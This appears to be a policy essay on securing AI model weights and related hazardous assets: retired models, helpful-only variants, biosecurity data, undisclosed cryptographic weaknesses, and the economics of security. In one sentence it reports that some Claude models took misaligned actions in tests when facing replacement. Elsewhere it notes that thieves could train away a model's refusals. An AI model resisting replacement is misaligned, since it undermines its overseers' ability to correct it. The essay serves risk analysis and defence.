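In the imaginary developer's inventory, the weights of the superseded flagship model rank seventh for commercial value but third for hazard. They would have ranked near the top for both when the firm sold that model as its best. Their commercial value has since fallen faster than their marginal hazard.

A model loses commercial value when a better one replaces it, but rarely all of it, because some customers still prefer the old model and a rival might find traces of the training recipe in its weights. Its marginal hazard falls when anyone can download a model with the same dangerous abilities, or when defences against those abilities improve, regardless of what the firm sells.

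### Two timelines

Suppose a developer releases a flagship model at month 0 and retires it at month 12. The table uses invented dates to show two ways the model's hazard might fade.

| Month | Open models catch up early | One ability takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | They match all the flagship's dangerous abilities | They match all but one, such as help with virology |
| 12 | The developer retires the flagship | The developer retires the flagship |
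| 30 | No change | They match the last dangerous ability |
| Time when only the hazard ranking protects the weights | None | 18 months |

In the first case, a leak stops adding danger while the model is still on sale, so the hazard doesn't outlast the commercial value. In the second, a firm that bases its security on revenue would relax it at month 12, even though a thief could still use the weights to do something no free model allows.

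The gap is the number of months between the end of a model's commercial value and the point when its last dangerous ability stops adding danger. It is zero if the added danger ends first. Because the end of the added danger depends on whichever ability takes longest to fade, knowing that open models catch up in six months on average doesn't help much if they take thirty months to match one dangerous ability.

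A thief may also be able to improve an old model by applying newer techniques to its weights. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. These techniques also improve open models, so the marginal hazard from a stolen model may not rise. But a firm shouldn't rely on the tests it ran at launch to judge the hazard now.

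### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding an older closed model that does about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* both cover cyberattack skills. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI (2026), assessed GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a visual reasoning test based on photos of furniture assembly.

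| Ability | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Overall | About 6 months | CAISI, July 2026 |
| Cyberattacks | About 4 months | CAISI, July 2026 |
| Cyberattacks | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on long ones | AISI, July 2026 |
| Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months | Barry, October 2026 |
| Visual reasoning | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |

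By these figures, open models would usually match a flagship within a year of its release, but the estimated lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

The lag can also be much longer for the hardest tasks within one field. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

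Open models can also match a closed model's ability gradually. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. An attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, roughly the same as a single attempt with the best closed model. Against a real company, though, failed attempts might set off alarms.

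The evidence is less clear for biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes an August 2025 OpenAI test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model, and leading Chinese open models did about as well.

A model that does well on such tests may be a poor guide in the laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed transcripts from a 2025 study in which novices did laboratory work with an AI model's help. The models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, while models from 2026 did better. If these findings are right, the weights of a 2025 model may be less dangerous than its test scores suggested, and a would-be poisoner might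 do better with a newer model that is free to download.

### Why some hazards fade faster

A flaw in a browser stops being useful to attackers once everyone has installed the fix. After defenders have checked a program with models as good as the retired one and fixed the flaws those models found, a thief running the retired model should find few new ones. AISI describes the lag of open models behind closed ones as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare.

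That window can be short. Z.ai's training made GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company delayed releasing the weights, but only for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fixes can also help attackers at first, because they show where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

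Some organisations update far more slowly than browser users. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. A retired model that is good at attacking old equipment could therefore stay dangerous for years after browsers are safe from it.

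Biological hazards usually fade more slowly, because vaccines, drugs and checks on who orders synthetic DNA take time. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that two US senators introduced a biosecurity bill in February 2026, when screening DNA orders was still voluntary for American companies.

Better defences and better open models both reduce the danger a leak would add, but only better defences make the public safer. When an open model matches a retired model's help with viruses, leaking the retired weights adds less danger because similar help is already available. The open model may also have weak safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that even the most cautious open model refused fewer than half of a set of dangerous biology questions. A firm can reasonably relax its protection of old weights once an open model matches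 them, but it shouldn't describe the change as good news.

### Keep, store, delete or release

If people still use a retired model, the developer has to keep its weights on working machines and should keep them at the same protection tier. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, 22 months after releasing it. Many users and researchers had found the model especially interesting. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to it, and others can apply for API access. Anthropic says it can't do this for every model because the cost is roughly proportional to the number of models it serves.

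If hardly anyone needs the model, offline storage is usually better. The firm can encrypt the weights, put them on a few disconnected drives and keep the keys somewhere else. A thief would then need to get into the building, and fewer employees would have a reason to open the files. However, researchers have to wait for a copy. Drives also fail, so the firm needs a spare and should check occasionally that it can still run the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that the company would keep GPT-4's weights on a special hard drive for future historians.

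Anthropic went much further in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), promising to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to bring old models back for users and researchers, and it thinks the models may have interests that matter morally. Safety is another reason, because some Claude models took misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement, and Anthropic thinks retiring models in ways they find less troubling may make such behavior less likely.

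None of these reasons depends on sales, so Anthropic may have to guard weights for decades after they stop earning money. It didn't say how securely it would store them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi points out that Anthropic's promise to preserve weights lasts only as long as the company. He suggests arranging for someone else to take over any weights that aren't yet safe to release. Otherwise, a bankrupt developer might have to sell a dangerous retired model to pay its creditors.

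Deleting the weights ends the risk of theft, provided the firm finds every copy. It is a good choice for a variant that has little research value but would be dangerous if stolen, such as one that testers trained to help with weapons. But the firm can't test a deleted model to find out why it gave someone dangerous advice, and it may have a legal duty to keep the weights as evidence. Deleting the weights also doesn't delete the training recipe, which needs its own protection.

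Releasing the weights lets anyone study, adapt and run the model, and the firm no longer has to pay to keep it secret. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has released several older models. It published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 under the permissive Apache 2 licence (Willison, *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, 2024). In August 2025 it released Grok 2.5, which Musk called the company's best model of the previous year. He promised then to release Grok 3 within about six months (Jiang, *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*), and repeated the promise in February 2026 (TechBriefly, *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model*, 2026).

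xAI seems to release its models according to their commercial age. The licence for the August release forbids using the model to train other large models, as The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* notes. That gives xAI some protection against rivals, but a criminal would ignore it. The release probably added little danger because better open models were already available. A firm with an unusually dangerous old model couldn't rely on that, and a fixed six-month schedule wouldn't give it time to find out.

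OpenAI has mostly kept its old flagships closed and released new models instead. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* describes the two that OpenAI launched in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI trained both only on text, with a focus on science, mathematics and code. A developer that builds a model for release can choose the training data with that in mind and test how easily someone could remove the safeguards. It can run the same tests on an old flagship but can't easily change what the model has learned.

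Releasing a model's weights helps some groups more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this using each group's chance of finding an equally useful substitute if the developer withholds the weights. Suppose a state laboratory has a 90% chance of finding one within a year and a small criminal group has a 40% chance. Releasing the weights raises both chances to 100%, adding 10 percentage points for the laboratory and 60 for the criminals. It might add just as much for a small company trying to defend itself. To decide whether a release is worthwhile, a firm should consider which groups still lack a substitute and what they would do with the model.

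### The European rule

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary guide that developers of general-purpose AI models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, developers that sign it promise enough security, throughout the model's life, to keep the risks from theft or unauthorised release acceptable. Retiring the model doesn't end this commitment. It stops applying only if:

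- the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download
- the developer publishes the model's own weights
- the developer securely deletes them

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement could begin on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before the rules took effect into compliance, including many that firms have since retired.

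The Code is right to ignore revenue. Publishing the weights ends the duty to protect them, because there is then nothing left to steal, but the developer must still judge the risks of publishing acceptable under another part of the Code. Better defences against the hazard do not end the duty, though they would reduce the security needed to keep the risk acceptable.

The exemption for inferior models is harder to apply, because one model can be worse than another at most things and better at a few. There are at least three ways to read it:

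| Retired model, compared with the best open one | Compare overall ability | Compare every ability | Compare each dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse at everything | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Worse overall but better at virology | Exempt | Protected | Protected |
| Worse overall but better at poetry | Exempt | Protected | Exempt |

Comparing overall ability could leave a dangerous virology model unprotected, while comparing every ability would keep a harmless model protected because it writes good poetry. The third reading best serves the commitment's aim of keeping the risks from theft acceptable, although the exemption refers only to "capabilities" in general.

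For some models, considering trade secrecy and considering public safety lead to the same conclusion. Epoch AI scores GPT-4o at 129 on its index and the open gpt-oss-120b at 141. Since gpt-oss-120b also came close to OpenAI's best closed model at the time on the biology test, stolen GPT-4o weights seem unlikely to give a weapon maker anything new.

Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic protected under ASL-3, is a harder case. Anthropic has since retired it, according to the model list *Anthropic models*. Epoch AI scores it at 143, well below the 152 of Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, although the error ranges just overlap. If only overall ability counted, Opus 4 would probably be exempt.

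Opus 4 may still be unusually good at biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 and compared it with earlier models. Although GPT-5.5 is far more capable overall than either Opus 4 or Kimi K2.6, Opus 4 scored higher on the questions it answered in two of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, which covered molecular biology and dangerous human pathogens.

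The comparison may overstate Opus 4's ability, because the model refused more than half the questions on the first test and more than 90% on the second, and the ones it answered could have been easier. But a thief with the weights could train away the refusals and might then get good answers to the questions it refused. Anthropic could settle this by running a helpful-only version of Opus 4 and the best open models on every question. If the open models did at least as well on those questions and on practical tasks, biological risk would be a much weaker reason for guarding Opus 4.

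A developer can't assume that a model it has just retired is weaker than the new one in the abilities that matter for hazard ranking. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), for example, found mixed changes in biology compared with earlier models and no distinct jump.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example of a comparison limited to one kind of harm. The developer judged, based partly on a trial in which people used the model, that Beam didn't materially add to what open models could already contribute to biological weapons. For chemical weapons it used a multiple-choice test, which it cautioned doesn't directly measure the ability to make a weapon. A firm could make the same comparisons for a retired model once or twice a year and whenever a much stronger open model appears.

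### Losing track of the weights

To store or delete a retired model reliably, a firm needs a complete list of its copies. During training, engineers regularly save checkpoints, or copies of the current weights, so that they can restart if something fails. They may also make compressed versions for cheaper machines, experimental versions and the helpful-only variant. When the model is retired, someone may secure the final version and forget the rest. A late checkpoint can be nearly as capable as the finished model, and it may never have had any safety training.

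The firm can check its register by searching its storage for files too large to be anything but weights and comparing them with the entries. Bad signs include unregistered copies, checkpoints whose only listed owner has left the company, and retired models that employees can still load with an ordinary research account.

Other companies may hold copies too. Rosen and Covino want the US National Security Agency to offer help with detecting threats to the developers of advanced models and to the data centres and other infrastructure that hold the weights. A cloud provider that served the model to customers may have copies in several countries, plus backups kept on its own schedule. If the contract ended with the product and nobody asked for proof of deletion, the firm doesn't know who can open those copies. The safest arrangement is to give partners only encrypted weights and keep control of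 the keys. The firm can then make forgotten copies unreadable by destroying the keys, except for any that someone has already decrypted and saved.

Automatic cost-cutting can also undo good decisions. Many storage systems move files that nobody has opened for a few months to a cheaper service, and a dangerous model's weights may go unopened for years. A firm should worry if a model's weights were moved on the day it stopped earning money and nobody first tested it against current open models. The firm can prevent this by making the storage system check the hazard label before moving a file, and by requiring the person responsible for that label to approve any move to weaker protection.

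## Dangerous assets with little commercial value

A firm's inventory probably includes retired models because they once earned money, but some dangerous assets never earn any. A firm will miss these assets if it lists only what it sells or what a rival would pay for, and its ranking will then omit them however it combines the scores.

Most of these assets are by-products of safety work. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, testers have to write questions, collect the model's answers and work out which are right. Managers read the report on the test, while the questions and answers stay in a project folder and nobody thinks of them as assets.

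### Where they come from

**Helpful-only models**, which do not refuse requests, come from the teams that train and test models. A developer may get one by saving a copy of a model before training it to refuse. Testers use it to see what the model can do without refusals, and a thief would want it because it doesn't refuse. Some testers also train a variant to be as dangerous as they can make it, to learn what a thief could achieve. Customers never get this variant, but its theft may do more harm than the theft of any other model.

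**Transcripts and answer keys** come from testers and outside specialists who write and grade the questions. The firm keeps the transcripts in case someone disputes a result, and the keys so it can give the next model the same test. Novices often can't tell a model's good advice from its bad advice, so an answer an expert has marked correct could help them more than a model would. A leak would also spoil the test, because later models might learn the answers in training. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests AI agents on biosecurity tasks, includes two paired examples and restricts access to the full set of 107.

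**Filtered data** is material that a data team removes from a training set because it looks dangerous. The team may keep it to improve the filter, or to check that the filter isn't discarding harmless chemistry. Much of it comes from the public web, but the filter has already picked the dangerous documents out of an enormous number of harmless ones, so a thief wouldn't have to search for them.

The thief might also use the data to teach an open-weight model what its developer left out. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. The model then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that some of them later trained the model on such viruses and improved its predictions about these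 viruses.

A firm produces **biological datasets** in its own laboratory or pays others to produce them, and keeps them to train models or check their predictions. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* identifies a current limit on biological models, a shortage of functional data, meaning measurements of what genes and proteins do. A leak of such measurements could therefore add more danger than a leak of sequences that anyone can download. The added danger may fall as automated laboratories make the measurements easier to repeat. Some of these datasets would interest a drug company, but a firm that sells only chatbots may not notice their commercial value.

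**Unpatched software flaws** are found by security testers and, increasingly, by models. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability, could find and exploit flaws on its own, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). A firm keeps its records of a flaw at least until the software's maintainers have fixed it. A leak before then would show attackers a flaw they could still exploit. The danger from any one flaw is usually brief, but the firm will accumulate records of unpatched flaws if models find them faster than maintainers can fix them.

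### How to find them

A firm can find most of these assets by asking its test, data and safety teams what they have that they wouldn't want published, and why. The reason shows which ranking the asset belongs in. If a team can say only that it has never published the asset, it should look for a reason to protect it or consider publishing it.

Some follow-up questions are likely to turn up things the team has forgotten:

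- What did you cut from your last published report, and where is the full version?
- What have you filtered out or blocked, and does a copy still exist?
- Which contractors and cloud services have copies?
- What would you still need this for in a year?

Someone from outside the team should ask which dangerous assets it holds, because people who read dangerous answers every day may stop noticing that they are dangerous. The end of a test is a good time to ask, while the people who ran it still remember where everything is. A team may also keep quiet if declaring an asset only brings more rules, so it helps if the firm offers to take over storage. The resulting list needs its own hazard label because a thief could use it to learn what to look for.

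### Create, delete, hold or hand over

The safest choice is not to create the asset. Testers can sometimes use a harmless task that requires the same skills as the dangerous one. They learn less about the danger this way, because a model may do better or worse on the real task than on the substitute.

A firm can also leave hazardous data out of training, but the model may become worse at legitimate work. The developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, left out viral proteins, and its performance on virus-related tests fell noticeably, a loss that would also affect vaccine researchers. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that the most competitive models start from very large amounts of general data, so a developer that excludes a lot may fall behind.

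If the firm deletes the asset after use, nobody can check the old result. If next year's model scores twice as high, testers without the earlier transcripts can't tell whether the model improved or the graders became more lenient. The firm can reduce this problem by keeping the scores, the grading rules and a harmless summary. That works less well for answer keys, because the firm would have to pay experts to write new questions and answers, and the new questions might be easier or harder than the old ones.

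If later research needs the asset itself, the firm can keep it in one place and have one team control access. Some health databases use "trusted research environments", in which approved researchers bring their code to the data and only checked results leave. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes something similar for AI tools, with checks on who the users are and access rules that depend on a tool's risk. Managed access also lets the holder see how people use the tool.

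Central control slows research, though. Bloomfield and colleagues write that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and that scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Keeping the assets in one store also means a thief could take them all at once, so the firm should encrypt each one separately.

Passing an asset to a government body makes most sense when officials can do something with it that the firm can't, such as warning the operators of military networks. Later research may suffer most, because if officials classify the material, researchers without a security clearance can't use it and the firm's own staff may no longer be free to discuss it. An intelligence agency might also prefer to exploit a software flaw rather than get it fixed, so the firm should normally tell the software's maintainers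 as well. Unless the firm deletes its own copy, the asset can be stolen from either the firm or the government.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Biologists and lawyers have proposed a scheme to protect one of these kinds of asset, biological data. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues argued in *Science* in early 2026 for controls on a small part of new biological data. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. The reasoning, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains, is that nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web.

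Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues base the framework's five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), listed below, on what an AI model could learn from the data.

| Level | What falls in it | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
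| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users prove their identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on how viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, and resist immunity or treatment | Approval for each use, in a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the natural virus, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

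Despite the similar names, these levels don't correspond to laboratory biosafety levels. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the choice by a guaranteed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the detailed rules, which would also bind private companies.

Restricting access to data could slow the response to a new outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, suggests that much early research on the virus might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Scientists shared the first genome openly on January 10, 2020, and vaccine makers were choosing their candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but an expert panel would have had to decide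 in January 2020 whether the new virus was causing one. Restrictions that lapse automatically when a new virus starts infecting people, unless the panel objects, would avoid much of that delay, but they would release the data when officials know least about the virus.

The levels are also based on the assumption that functional data is more dangerous than sequences, which may turn out to be wrong. Several models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If models can learn enough that way, guarding functional data won't prevent much, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the framework.

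The scheme is also vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing American rules for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, yet they define their own data levels by what the data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. They leave the Board to turn this into clear rules about virus families and quantities of data. The scheme covers only new data, requires expensive secure computing, and would need other countries to adopt similar rules.

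Without waiting for a law, a developer could use the levels to give its own virus data a hazard label, since the levels don't depend on what the data would sell for.

### The December 2026 cryptography disclosure

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company's researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms that internet security depends on. Because the mathematics itself is at fault, the remedy is to replace the affected algorithms. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies didn't name those algorithms, describe their methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings.

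The companies told the US government before the public, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies but gave no details. According to the joint statement, the new post-quantum standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

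Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms currently in use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, so its confirmation may not have been fully independent.

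Anthropic has published other findings of this kind. In July 2026 it described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. On November 30 it published a theoretical attack on two of the new post-quantum standards and said the attack posed no practical danger. The withheld findings may be no more impressive as mathematics, but they are more dangerous because people rely on the algorithms they affect.

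Neither company sells ways to break encryption, so the main reason to keep the findings secret is to prevent harm. A foreign intelligence service might still pay a great deal for them, though a developer that sold them would probably destroy its own business. Early knowledge of the findings would also have been useful to traders. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared as investors tried to understand the warnings.

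The methods are a more ordinary commercial asset. Rivals would want them if they work on other mathematical problems, and might also infer from the dates of the discoveries how quickly each company's unreleased models are improving. A firm should list the weaknesses and the methods separately, because the weaknesses would no longer need a hazard label once nobody relied on the affected algorithms, while the methods might keep their commercial label.

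### Secrecy, defenders and staged disclosure

This kind of secrecy can slow down the people it is supposed to protect. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA told organisations to list the public-key algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment they can't update. A hospital that can afford to replace only one system this year would also want to know which algorithm is weak.

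Outsiders also can't check a result they haven't seen. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) distinguishes a cryptographic result worth publishing from one that breaks the encryption on real traffic. In early December, nobody outside a small circle could tell which kind of result this was. Otto linked the NSA's warning to Anthropic's November 30 research, but the companies later said the two were unrelated. Caputo and colleagues report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was.

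Secrecy may gain defenders only a little time, because other people may find the same weaknesses. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third developer or a state could too.

Supporters of secrecy can reply that staged disclosure is an option between telling everyone and telling nobody. It means telling a few people at first, then giving more people more detail as the danger falls. Security researchers often handle software flaws this way. They tell the maintainers privately, wait for a fix and then publish, often by a deadline they announced at the start.

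This reply is fairly strong for the December findings, because defenders can act without knowing the details. The advice is to move to the post-quantum standards, whichever algorithm is weak. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move, which was several years away, to the first half of 2027. The hospital would know that it should begin, though it would still have to guess where to start.

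Staged disclosure can also include outside checking. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which has 21 members from universities and companies, advises on how to disclose a cryptographic break and talk to those affected. It launched in late November amid rumours about AI and encryption (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). A group like this could examine a secret result and tell the public how serious it is without revealing how it works.

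Some cryptographic attacks are easier to verify than others. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a full attack is very easy to verify, because anyone with the code can see whether it recovers secret keys. A firm could also keep the code secret and show that the attack works by decrypting a test message that outsiders have encrypted. A method that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but human experts often still need to confirm that it proves the right statement.

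Staged disclosure is weakest at its last stage. Anthropic and OpenAI set no date for publishing their methods. American federal agencies have until 2030 to finish moving to the new standards, and Britain's highest-priority systems have until the end of that year. If the weaknesses allow someone to read encrypted messages, even a completed move won't protect messages that a spy recorded earlier, which could be a reason to wait even longer. A firm can at least decide in advance who will learn what, which event will start the next stage, and when it will review what is still secret if that event never happens.

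Some assets may never reach the last stage. A transcript that explains how to make a poison cannot be patched, whereas maintainers can fix a flaw and engineers can replace an algorithm. The firm can tell other developers which safeguard failed and how often, and it can give vetted researchers supervised access, but it may have to keep the answers secret indefinitely or delete them.

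## How much security each reason pays for

Once a firm has found and labelled its dangerous assets, it has to decide how much to spend protecting them. A firm that counts only its own losses will probably spend too little on assets that mainly endanger other people, and may spend too much on assets that matter only to rivals.

### The external cost of a theft

An external cost is the part of a loss that falls on people other than the firm that could have prevented it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a 5% chance each year of having its best model's weights stolen, and that a security programme costing $100 million a year would cut that chance to 2%. A theft would cost the firm $2 billion and outsiders another $20 billion. The programme's expected annual saving is the loss multiplied by the three-percentage-point reduction in risk.

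| | Firm only | Firm and outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $2 billion | $22 billion |
| Expected saving per year | $60 million | $660 million |
| Cost of the programme per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Net result per year | $40 million loss | $560 million gain |

The firm's managers reasonably decline to buy the programme because it would lose the firm money, even though it would be well worth the price to society as a whole. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) describes the same problem in cybersecurity generally, where companies can rationally invest less than society needs because some of the costs of an attack fall on others.

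The firm would still buy some security. Suppose the first $20 million of the programme cuts the risk from 5% to 3.5%. That saves the firm $30 million, so it spends the money. The other $80 million would cut the risk from 3.5% to 2%, which would also save the firm only $30 million. The firm therefore doesn't spend the $80 million, even though doing so would save $330 million in all. A developer can have a large and competent security team and still spend too little.

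External costs don't justify every security measure, though. If spending another $1 billion a year cut the risk of theft only from 2% to 1%, it would reduce expected losses by $220 million in all, so even a firm that cared equally about everyone should not spend the money. A theft would have to cost $100 billion for the spending to break even.

### What nobody can measure well

The programme's cost is the easiest figure to estimate, although slower research is harder to price than guards and software. The other figures are much less certain.

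Nobody knows the yearly chance of theft, partly because victims often don't notice it. In the February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, argued that most attacks by states are never detected. Ladish's evidence was that most targets in leaked records from the US National Security Agency had never appeared in public reports of attacks.

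It is also hard to know how much a programme reduces the risk, as the disagreement among RAND's experts suggests. A later RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared security rules in several American industries but found too little public data to say which rules produced the best security.

The loss to outsiders is the most uncertain figure. Mitch and colleagues point out that AI, unlike nuclear energy or electric power, has little precedent for how a private company's security failure could seriously harm society.

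Some conclusions don't need precise figures. With the other numbers unchanged, the programme is worth buying for society if outsiders would lose more than about $1.3 billion, so the estimate of $20 billion could be almost 15 times too high without changing the answer. The firm's own decision is more sensitive to its estimated loss of $2 billion, because it would buy the programme if a theft would cost it more than about $3.3 billion. The largest developers could plausibly lose that much. Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

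The firm would also buy the programme if it expected to bear slightly more than a fifteenth of the outsiders' losses itself, through lawsuits or lost customers. But a court can't collect $20 billion from a firm that doesn't have it, so the threat of lawsuits gives the firm less reason to guard against the worst disasters.

The calculation also assumes that a thief who fails will give up. If the thief steals a similar model from another developer instead, the first firm has saved its $2 billion but the public may be no safer. Security at one firm protects the public most when other firms with similar models are also hard to steal from.

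### When a firm spends too much

When a rival steals a firm's business plan, the rival gains much of what the firm loses. Suppose the firm loses $50 million in profits and the rival gains $40 million. Ignoring effects on customers, society loses only $10 million. If spending $1 million a year cuts the annual chance of theft from 10% to 5%, the firm reduces its expected loss by $2.5 million a year, so it buys the protection. Society's expected loss falls by only $500,000, which is less than the protection costs, so the firm spends too much from society's point of view.

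The usual reply is that theft weakens the incentive to invest. A firm that expects rivals to steal its work may not do the work, and the calculation above leaves out the products customers would then never get. In this example, the protection would be worth its price if it also encouraged at least $500,000 of useful investment a year. Rivals also spend money on stealing, which is a waste for society even when they succeed.

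This reply is stronger for a training recipe than for a business plan. A recipe may take years of expensive experiments, and a developer might not pay for them if it expected to lose the results. But a firm needs to plan next year's prices even if a rival might read the plan.

Some of the loss from stolen weights is also a rival's gain. But even if the firm's entire $2 billion went to a rival, the programme would still save outsiders $600 million a year, six times its cost. Correcting for the rival's gain therefore matters a great deal when the asset is a business plan, but hardly at all when it is a set of very dangerous weights.

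### Do commercial incentives already suffice?

The case against government involvement, which Mitch and colleagues set out and then answer, is that AI developers already want to protect their intellectual property and reputations. Several have published promises to strengthen security as their models become more capable, and many have the money and expertise to do it without help.

The growth of Anthropic's security team supports this view. Ladish recalled that the team had two part-time members in 2022. By early 2024 it had a few dozen people and planned to double in size, without any law requiring it to.

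Reputation might also improve security at other companies through what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on its competitors (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

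This is the testimony of one executive with a stake in the matter, and he gives no figures. The mechanism may also work less well for security than for other practices, because recruits can easily find out whether a company publishes safety research but not whether a foreign intelligence service could steal its weights. Amodei himself accepts that commercial competition can also cause a "race to the bottom".

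Mitch and colleagues answer that competition gives developers a reason to cut corners. Strong security slows research, and a developer that thinks its rivals are neglecting security may not want to be the only one to slow down. They cite former employees who described a lax approach to safety and security. They also note that developers use different standards and disagree about the danger. Meta's chief AI scientist at the time had called fears of an AI catastrophe "preposterously ridiculous".

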